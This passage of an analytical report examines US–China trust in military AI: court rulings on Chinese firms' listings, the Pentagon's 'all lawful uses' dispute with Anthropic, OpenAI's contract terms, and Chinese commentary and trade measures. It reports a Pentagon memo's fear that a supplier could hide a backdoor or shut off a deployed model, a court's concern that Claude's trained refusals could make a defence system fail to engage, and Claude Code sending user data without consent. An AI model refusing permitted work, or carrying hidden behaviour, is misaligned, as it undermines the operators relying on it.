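The appeals court disagreed with Friedman about the evidence. The Pentagon had written a section on how DJI contributes to China's defence industry, but blacked out everything below the heading in the public version, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*. Friedman had not read the classified version, so the appeals judges sent the case back for him to read it. It is unclear how much weight his remark about DJI's policies still carries. Even if DJI wins, it will stay on the list for now, because in June 2026 the Pentagon gave different reasons for listing it.

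The same judges accepted that DJI was receiving state help. The Pentagon's main source was a news article listing the benefits that technology centres receive. DJI's lawyers said that the company had never received help through the award, but Garcia, writing for the court, dismissed this as a "self-serving assertion by counsel". Courts give agencies wide latitude in such cases, so the Pentagon needed only evidence that a reasonable person might accept. A bare denial could hardly overcome such evidence, though financial accounts showing no subsidy might have had a better chance.

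Hesai won on procedure because the Pentagon had not shown the company its unclassified evidence or let it respond before deciding. The government argued that a warning would help companies conceal their ownership or move assets into new firms, the same concealment problem that Kot describes. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) replied that the Pentagon had not explained why Hesai would do this, especially since Hesai already knew it was a target. Clough (2026) reports in *Hesai Deprived Due Process Over DOD List, DC Circ. Says* that the court did not decide whether the evidence against Hesai was good enough and let the designation remain in effect.

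No judge had ruled on Alibaba's listing itself by late October 2026. The order it won lets the Pentagon hire contractors that share lobbyists with Alibaba. This is useful to the company because Washington's largest lobbying firms had rushed to drop Chinese clients, as The Business Times' *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting* reported. Tencent, listed since 2025, has also been seeking removal from the list, but no court appears to have ruled in its case.

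### The H200 exception

In January 2026 the Commerce Department seemed to bring end-use assurances back. Its default had been to refuse licences to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI chip. Under a new rule, it would consider applications case by case. Chinese buyers could not use the chips for military purposes and had to show they had adequate security procedures, including checks on customers who might use the chips remotely.

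The rule also required an independent American laboratory to test the chips before export to confirm how powerful they were. The testing could not establish what a buyer in Shenzhen would do with them a year later. To assess that, the department still depended largely on what the buyer and seller told it, and on what its own investigators or American intelligence could discover.

The department also capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. A cap limits the damage if an assurance proves false, but it does not make the assurance more believable. Nvidia also had better chips by then, which it still could not sell to China. The exception is therefore weak evidence that Washington trusted Chinese buyers again, since it may only have decided that it could tolerate being wrong about this chip.

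## American labs' defence contracts and whether their limits hold

Alibaba denies supplying the PLA, while American frontier developers announce their military contracts in press releases. It is uncertain whether a developer can keep the limits it sets on work for its own country's armed forces, particularly once the government wants those limits removed.

### Bans that the companies dropped

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". It said it would still work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, so the principles were not strictly a civilian-use declaration. Google removed the list in February 2025.

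Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. The company then deleted those words and kept a narrower rule against using its services to develop or use weapons. Meta made an exception to its own military restriction for American agencies that November. Three large American developers withdrew or loosened a military restriction within about thirteen months.

There is no public evidence that the government forced any of the labs to change its policies. The labs controlled those policies and chose to change them, much as Northquay's new owners did, so the problem was that their limits were not durable.

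American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work.

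In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, so a company could earn much less. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* calls Anthropic's a "$200 million contract", but the court order describes a two-year agreement for "up to $200 million". A rival looking for structural ties would care more about whether a contract exists than about its value, although a small contract is easier to give up.

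### "All lawful uses"

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, issued a memorandum on AI strategy. In a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". Under such a provision, the military may use a model for anything the law allows, and the developer cannot add its own restrictions.

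The term shifts the decision about which uses are acceptable from the company to the government's lawyers. For example, an agency might want to use a model to combine millions of Americans' purchases, movements and messages into individual profiles. If the lawyers conclude that each step is legal, a company that has accepted the term has no contractual grounds to object, though it could still argue in public or decline to renew the contract.

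The law in question is also American law, which protects Americans much better than it protects anyone else and allows the armed forces to spy on foreign governments and kill enemy soldiers in wartime. The word "lawful" would therefore do little to reassure a foreign general staff.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon, writing as the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The eight are SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some mainly supply chips or computing capacity, not frontier models. The Pentagon described the work as part of a strategy for "warfighting, intelligence, and enterprise operations" and mentioned no limits set by any company. This omission does not prove that there are none, since OpenAI had already published three.

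More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, in five months. Vaynman and Volpe would call this a high level of technology integration, which makes foreign inspection less likely.

Anthropic was not among the eight.

### Two limits and a deadline

By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon, which had never been limited to civilian use, allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon would select and attack people without human control. Both restrictions had been in place throughout, and the Pentagon had not treated them as a security risk.

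In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two.

The Pentagon had said that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. This was the Pentagon's own declaration of intended use, and Anthropic, an American company with a security clearance, wanted it in the contract. The dispute was not about a mission that Claude was holding up.

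On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term.

Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. As an alternative, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. It is odd to threaten both, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

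Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some of them. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That same morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

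### What each side argued

Michael also wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. He argued that a supplier gives itself an "operational veto" when it insists on terms that allow fewer uses than the law does. By his account, Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander would understandably object to that, even if such a call were never needed.

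Michael's second argument was about reliability. Even experts can't fully explain a language model's answers, and he feared that a hostile supplier could hide a bias or a backdoor in one. He also cited an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) made the case more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses".

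Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows things that "existing law was not written to address". If that is correct, a promise to stay within the law would not resolve its concern.

These reasons also affect how long the limits might last. The limit on autonomous weapons is based on today's models being unreliable, so it loses its justification once models become reliable enough, and Anthropic is working to make its models more reliable. The argument about surveillance could last longer, at least until Congress changes the law. The limit on autonomous weapons is therefore probably less durable, although it matters more to a rival's army, which has almost no interest in the limit on spying on Americans.

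Amodei wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, and that the exceptions he sought "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", as NDTV Profit quotes him. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This weakens Michael's charge that Anthropic wanted a veto, since Anthropic could not control a customer that was free to leave. But replacing a model that staff already use in classified systems takes months, and Michael could fairly have worried about that period.

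### Two statutes, two rulings

Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief to the appeals court that the Pentagon had designated the company twice, under two different laws. The company had to challenge the designations in separate courts, and it won one case and lost the other.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Date and judges | 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin | 25 September 2026, 2–1: Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, with Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting |
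| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Also a supplier's own control over how its product behaves |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary "may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as a law against "covert acts or hacks", but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She found no reason to believe Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

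The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael said that Anthropic might well shut Claude off or alter it around the time of an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. By the end, nobody disputed that Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other company's "black box". In Lin's view, the government was left only with the claim that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic, which it based largely on Anthropic's statements to the press.

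The timing supports Lin's reading, because Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided it instead. Lin therefore ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing. Her finding on the hearing relied partly on the August ruling in favour of Hesai, the Chinese sensor maker.

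However, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's limits. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". She struck down the government's punishment of Anthropic, but the government could have quietly dropped the company without punishing it.

Section 4713 is part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing, and the administrative law blog Notice & Comment describes it as rarely used. It also covers a supplier who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit majority read that phrase as "arrange, operate, or control", which requires no ill will, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)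 reports that Judges Katsas and Rao had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions". The ruling depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

According to the judges, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". In the judges' view, the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage". They also pointed to tasks that Claude had already refused for government users, and to the dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation.

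The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved these problems. The incident the government kept citing in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial Claude, not Claude Gov. But the majority's general point doesn't depend on that incident, because Anthropic trains its models and a customer cannot fully predict how they will behave.

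Henderson thought the majority had stretched the law too far. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". A contractor in Anthropic's position would now have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

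The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since the statute it was applying did not require a bad motive. That may reconcile the two readings of the law, but not the findings about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that the Pentagon would not have done the same over the contract terms alone. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the appeals judges found the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential. Both motives could have been present, but the courts disagree about which was decisive.

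The majority's treatment of procedure is harder to reconcile with Hesai's case. In August the D.C. Circuit would not presume that a chance to respond before being listed would have made no difference for Hesai. In September, according to Anthropic's petition for a rehearing, the majority excused a similar lack of notice because a response "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. On this point, the court thus gave a Chinese company more benefit of the doubt than an American one, although both companies stayed on their respective lists.

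### What is still in force

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling. The company argued that the ruling had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing that month, and neither side had announced a settlement.

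In the meantime, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it, but other federal agencies can still use Claude. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that, during the California case, the Justice Department said Pentagon contractors could use Claude in work for their other customers. This restriction is much narrower than the boycott Hegseth had announced, which the government no longer defends.

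On CNBC on 20 November, Michael still called Anthropic "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that its terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". Those restrictions are broader than the two limits in the court record. He may have been describing Anthropic's usual terms, or simplifying for television, but a foreign viewer would have misunderstood what the company had refused.

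### Written limits and trained limits

Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were, in Lin's words, "purely contractual". Anthropic can't see what Pentagon users ask Claude, or the risk scores that Claude Gov records for their requests. If a unit had used Claude to sort through Americans' private messages, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a leak or a newspaper.

Meta had the same problem with ChatBIT, although anyone could download Llama, while only approved users could access Claude Gov. A rival state is even worse off, because it would have to trust that the Pentagon was complying and that Anthropic could notice a breach.

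A developer that can't monitor its customer can enforce a limit only by training the model to refuse. The refusal works even on a closed network with nobody from the company present. It would also be better evidence for outsiders than a contract clause, if they could test the model. But the D.C. Circuit counted this practice as a supply-chain risk in its September ruling, so an American developer that makes its limits more effective also gives the Pentagon better grounds for excluding it.

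The ruling allows exclusion but does not require it, and the Pentagon can accept built-in safeguards when they suit it. It accepted OpenAI's.

### What OpenAI kept

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its limits look similar to Anthropic's at first, but the Pentagon accepted them, so the difference must lie in the wording or in OpenAI's relationship with the Pentagon.

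| | Limits Anthropic refused to drop | OpenAI's agreement, as it describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance; later wording protects "U.S. persons and nationals" |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No directing autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control |
| Other decisions | No limit in dispute | No high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" |
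| Permitted uses | Lawful uses outside the two limits | "All lawful purposes" |
| How the company would notice a breach | It can't see the Pentagon's requests | It runs the models in the cloud, with its own safety filters and cleared staff |

OpenAI's contract bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause has no effect where none of these requires it. The Pentagon's policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves plenty of room for interpretation, and does not ban autonomous weapons. Anthropic's limit would have applied even to an autonomous weapon that the Pentagon considered legal.

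This is probably why the Pentagon accepted one set of limits but not the other. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to keep following its existing rules. No court has tested OpenAI's view that the contract's limits would still hold if those rules were later loosened.

In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about them "straight up lies". His judgment deserves some caution because OpenAI had just taken over his customer. On enforcement, OpenAI's arrangement looks stronger than Anthropic's was. A company that runs the model on its own terms in the cloud has some chance of noticing a forbidden use, whereas Anthropic had almost none.

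Detecting a breach is only useful if the company then acts. OpenAI's remedy is to terminate the contract, and it has seen what happened to a company that the Pentagon considered uncooperative. OpenAI may be prepared to terminate anyway, but a rival cannot know this in advance and would not learn about a classified breach that OpenAI settled quietly.

### What the refusal tells a rival

Foreign observers can take some encouragement from this. An American developer refused a demand from its own defence ministry, said so publicly, sued the government and won in one court. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that American companies simply do what the state tells them. The refusal is also much better evidence of sincerity than a press release, because a company that didn't care about its limits would probably have dropped them by the deadline.

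The award's $200 million ceiling was the smallest part of what Anthropic expected to lose. The company told the California court that the full set of measures against it would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. These loss estimates are Anthropic's own, made while it was asking a judge for protection, but nobody rebutted them.

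The refusal did not ruin Anthropic. The company listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, and the price closed 17% above the offer on the first day, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The injunction Lin granted in March had protected the company from the worst consequences, and the refusal may have won it some goodwill. But Amodei could not have known any of this in February, and a signal's value depends on how much the sender expected to lose by sending it.

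The refusal did much less to restrain the American armed forces, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Eight companies had signed up for its classified networks by May. To see how little one company can do, suppose that five developers could each supply a suitable model, and that each independently has a 0.6 chance of refusing a particular use. The chance that all five refuse is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. If one of them is certain to refuse, the chance rises only to 0.6⁴, or about 0.13.

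Real companies don't decide independently. The others may be less willing to refuse after seeing how Anthropic was treated, which would make the true figure lower. Pressure from staff could raise it. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, but their employers still signed with the Pentagon.

Since February 2026, a rival therefore has more reason to believe that Claude will not direct autonomous weapons, but no more reason to believe that American frontier AI in general will not. An army preparing to face those weapons cares much more about the second claim. In the earlier calculation, Anthropic improved its own s but could not lower d for the country.

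A rival state would not have been safe from Claude either. Al Jazeera, as summarised by Adevărul, reported that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that it also supported operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Neither use necessarily broke Anthropic's limits, since the company objected only to mass surveillance of Americans and to weapons that kill without human control. To Venezuela or Iran, a supplier with those two limits would have seemed little different from one with none.

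The Defense Production Act may matter more to a foreign planner than the designation Hegseth eventually chose, because compulsion would take away a developer's control of its model, as the emergency law did to Northquay, while exclusion leaves that control in place. Hegseth never invoked the act, and it is unclear whether a court would let him use it to remove a company's restrictions. But he raised it in a contract dispute over uses the Pentagon said it had no plans for, and a planner would have to assume that a serious crisis would make the government more willing to use it.

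## How China reads American claims, and how alike the two cases are

Chinese officials commented on the Pentagon's plans for AI within days of its break with Anthropic. On 3 March 2026, Shenzhen TV asked China's foreign ministry about reports that the Pentagon was talking with leading AI developers about tools to search China's power grids and other sensitive networks for weaknesses. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that Washington asks major technology companies "to directly serve US geopolitical, political and military targets", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026).

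Eight days later a journalist asked Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of AI and its use of AI in Venezuela and Iran. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that he objected to "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". He also warned that the dystopia in *The Terminator* "could one day come true", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits in war*.

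Neither spokesperson mentioned that an American company had just refused the Pentagon. That would have complicated Mao's picture of companies that serve the state.

Jiang also said that humans must control all relevant weapon systems. This is China's own declaration of intended use, and he gave outsiders no way to check it. An American planner would have as much trouble relying on it as a Chinese planner would have relying on OpenAI's limits.

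### Three arguments in the commentary

Chinese journalists and academics discussed Anthropic's refusal much more freely. Two English-language surveys cover what they wrote. *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* is from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, and *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* is from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The commentators make three arguments, often in the same article, that have different consequences for an American company's claims.

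Some argue that the American state can compel access to a company's models. American officials have long said the same of the Chinese state and Chinese companies, and the Atlantic Council found Chinese analysts asking how much anyone should trust American AI if Washington has such powers too. The argument concerns control, so it bears on d, the chance of later diversion even if the developer is sincere. Its best support is Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which he never carried out.

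Others argue that company ethics give way to the state even when no law requires it. TMTPost, a Chinese business and technology outlet, wrote that there had never been a "neutral zone" in the race for artificial general intelligence, and that power would crush idealists such as Anthropic. Some commentators pointed to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause training at set danger thresholds. This is weak evidence, because the promise concerned the safety of Anthropic's own training, not military use.

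Google's contract with the Pentagon is a better example. Zhang Aoran discusses it in *Drawing the Line* (2026), a paper from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. According to press reports that Zhang cites, the contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It also says the military should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Zhang concludes that a company's published principles might not become constraints that anyone can verify on a classified network.

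Anthropic, however, kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. The argument that ethics give way therefore fits the Pentagon's overall supply of AI better than every individual supplier.

Chinese officials prefer a third argument, that Washington applies a double standard. After the Pentagon expanded its list in June, the commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and abusing state power to suppress Chinese companies. Gao Lingyun, a Chinese researcher quoted by the Atlantic Council, saw the Anthropic dispute as proof that national security had become "a political tool". ChinaTalk also finds it ironic that Washington warned for years that China would use AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, then punished a company that refused to support either.

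The complaint has some basis. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department put a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on its Entity List, citing a risk that the company was or could become involved in diverting advanced chips. According to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, the department described no specific violation. A Chinese analyst objected to restrictions based on "presumed risks". But, as with the Pentagon's list, proof of diversion would come too late to prevent it.

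A double standard would not make either country's claims more or less true, so the United States could be hypocritical and still be right about Alibaba. Applying the same standard to both countries' companies would also be awkward for both governments. Beijing wants others to overlook Alibaba's ties to the Chinese state and worry about OpenAI's ties to the American one, while Washington wants the opposite.

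The ethics argument is awkward for Beijing too. ChinaTalk reports that many Chinese observers think their country settled the matter long ago, because nobody there ever pretended that commercial AI companies could set their own limits on military use. If they are right, Alibaba can truthfully say it has no military plans, but it can't promise to refuse the PLA.

### A dissenting reading

Xinzhi Observatory, a column on the Chinese news site Guancha, took Anthropic's limits more seriously. It argued that the company "draws red lines in both directions" because Amodei worries about highly capable AI in anyone's hands, not about one particular country. On this reading, the same worry led Anthropic to accuse Chinese developers of copying its models and to refuse the Pentagon blanket permission.

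Unlike many of the mocking articles, this interpretation treats Anthropic as sincere, which fits the company's willingness to lose business. But Anthropic allowed the Pentagon almost every lawful use of Claude, while it blocks Chinese-controlled companies altogether. A Chinese planner could accept the column's account of Amodei's motives and still see Anthropic as a supplier to the other side.

Some Chinese academics worry less about Anthropic's motives than about how the dispute affects other companies. In the China Daily article *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* (Yang, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that punishing a company for its safeguards teaches others to put contracts first. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan expects the line between the commercial and military sectors to blur as militarisation advances. American officials say much the same about MCF. Sun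 also points out that AI is hard to count or verify, and that commercial confidentiality and military secrecy obstruct outside checks. These obstacles are close to the detection and disclosure problems that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

### Why the comments prove little about Chinese intelligence

None of this shows what the PLA's planners believe. The Atlantic Council cautions that the commentary reflects how Chinese authorities want to frame the dispute at home, where presenting American AI governance as chaotic helps them. Jiang Bin's remarks are cheap talk in the sense used earlier, because he could have given the same answer whether China's intelligence services considered Claude a serious threat or a distraction.

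The surveys are also selective. Their articles were chosen to interest English-speaking readers, and a joke about Anthropic on social media doesn't represent official opinion. An article in an official newspaper may be a slightly better guide. In February 2025 the People's Daily published an essay in which Professor Zhu Qichao treated the question of who is responsible for AI weapons' errors as unsettled. ChinaTalk takes this as a sign that Chinese leaders have not made up their minds about such weapons.

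China's trade measures are somewhat better evidence than these comments, because they cost Chinese exporters sales.

### What China has done

On 3 December 2024, China's commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods to American military users or for military uses. The notice, translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), does not define a military user. A separate clause generally barred sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to anyone in the United States.

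| Measure | Whom it affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on dual-use exports, December 2024 | American military users, and any military use | In force in late November 2026 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and stricter checks on graphite, December 2024 | All American buyers | Suspended until 27 January 2027; other licensing rules still apply |
| Export control list, June 2026 | Ten more American companies | Took effect on 22 June 2026 |
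| Ban on government purchases, June 2026 | 46 American companies, except for goods their subsidiaries make in China | Took effect on 22 June 2026 |
| Warning about Claude Code, July 2026 | Users of certain versions | Advice to uninstall or upgrade, not a ban |

Of the bans in the first two rows, China has suspended only the one on sales to the United States as a whole. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* reports that China suspended this ban in November 2025 and extended the suspension a year later. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund confirms in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the ban on military users remains in effect.

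China therefore still treats American civilian and military buyers differently, roughly as the United States treated Chinese buyers before 2022. Like the United States then, it has to rely partly on what buyers say they will do. It is unclear whether a cloud company that serves both hospitals and the Pentagon would count as a military user. If officials counted every company with a Pentagon contract as one, the ban would cover much of the American technology industry.

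The June lists do not go that far. *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (Tao and Qi, 2026) names drone makers, a maker of radar systems and two rare-earth companies among the ten. *China Bans State Procurement of Goods From 46 US Companies* (Sputnik, 2026) names 22 of the companies barred from government purchases, including Lockheed Martin and Shield AI, a military AI company. None of the ten or the 22 is a frontier developer. A Chinese trade expert told Tao and Qi that the measures had clear boundaries, unlike the American list. The claim is partly fair, but a company that mines rare earths is not really an arms maker.

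The timing looks more like retaliation than a response to anything American developers did. The 2024 notice came one day after Washington announced new chip controls. The June measures came two weeks after the Pentagon listed Alibaba, and the commerce ministry said they were partly a response to the listing, according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at US sanctions on tech giants* (2026). The measures may also reflect distrust, but they would probably look similar if Chinese officials had fully believed OpenAI's contract.

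The warning about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a clearer factual basis. On 8 July China's industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions could send a user's location and identity markers to Anthropic without consent. An Anthropic engineer had already confirmed that the company added such code in March, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. He called it an experiment to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, and said Anthropic was removing it. The ministry's warning did not allege any military purpose.

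Huang's *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Claude Code* points out that China has not approved Anthropic's services for public use and that Anthropic itself restricts access from China. The warning therefore did not cut off an approved product, though many Chinese engineers used Claude through foreign proxies. In June the Ministry of State Security had already warned that third-party services for reaching American models could expose users to spying, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. TechRadar also reports official efforts to reduce demand for AI chips on security grounds, but describes no specific measure against American chips.

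### The two systems side by side

Differences in law and politics affect both d and s, the chance that the developer is sincere. For a company such as OpenAI, which accepts military work, s is the chance that it means to keep its stated limits, and d is the chance that those limits later fail.

| | China | United States | Part of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal compulsion | Broad security duties; no public law that orders companies to give the PLA their models | Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use but did not | d |
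| Party or state presence in firms | Party organisations; state investors, some with small shares and large powers | Former officials and security-cleared staff | Mainly d |
| Contracts | Many public PLA contracts, but no proven direct sale of a frontier model by its developer | Publicly announced agreements for classified networks | s |
| Ability to refuse | Companies have resisted some data requests; no publicly known refusal of the PLA by a frontier developer | Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon excluded it | d; an actual refusal also raises s |
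| Courts and press | Little legal redress; party supervision of the press | Companies can sue and sometimes win; the press publishes leaks | Courts mainly d, press mainly s |
| Publication of terms | Some tender and award notices | OpenAI published part of its terms; others are known through leaks or not at all | s |

The contracts row appears to favour China, but a lack of proven contracts is less reassuring there because companies have more reason to hide contracts and journalists have less freedom to find them.

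China and the United States may be becoming more alike in how they legally compel AI companies. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export limits on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters, and Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, before the draft became final, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). In June the US Commerce Department had asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, but it later lifted the restriction.

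A developer that needs official permission to reach foreign customers has one more reason to keep officials happy. This probably raises d a little in both countries, even though neither government was ordering a company to help its army.

### The case for a difference in kind

An American company can refuse its own defence ministry and survive. Anthropic did so, and a judge found part of the resulting punishment unlawful. ChinaTalk quotes a user of a Taiwanese forum who doubted that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, would "dare" to tell the PLA how it could use DeepSeek's model. An anonymous comment doesn't prove anything about Liang, but no case has come to light of a Chinese company setting such limits on the PLA.

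A company's agreement is also more informative when it could have refused. Google and OpenAI signed with the Pentagon although they could have declined, so an observer can learn something about what they are willing to do. If a Chinese developer supplied the PLA, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had wanted to.

American courts even hear cases brought by Chinese companies. In October, Alibaba won an injunction against the Pentagon, which the state-run Global Times reported as an initial legal victory. That victory would be hard to explain if American judges simply did what the Pentagon wanted.

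The two cases may differ most in how much each country discloses. Working in Shanghai, Zhang Aoran wrote a detailed account of American military AI, drawing heavily on Pentagon statements, American news reports and congressional hearings. No American researcher could write a comparable account of a Chinese developer's dealings with the PLA from Chinese newspapers.

In the earlier calculation, a search had a 0.1 chance of detecting any military use that existed, so finding nothing raised the probability that there was none only from 0.5 to 0.53. If leaks, lawsuits and hearings raised the chance of detection to 0.5, finding nothing would raise that probability to 0.67. The same reasoning applies to a breach of OpenAI's limits. The figures are invented, but openness does make a lack of evidence more informative.

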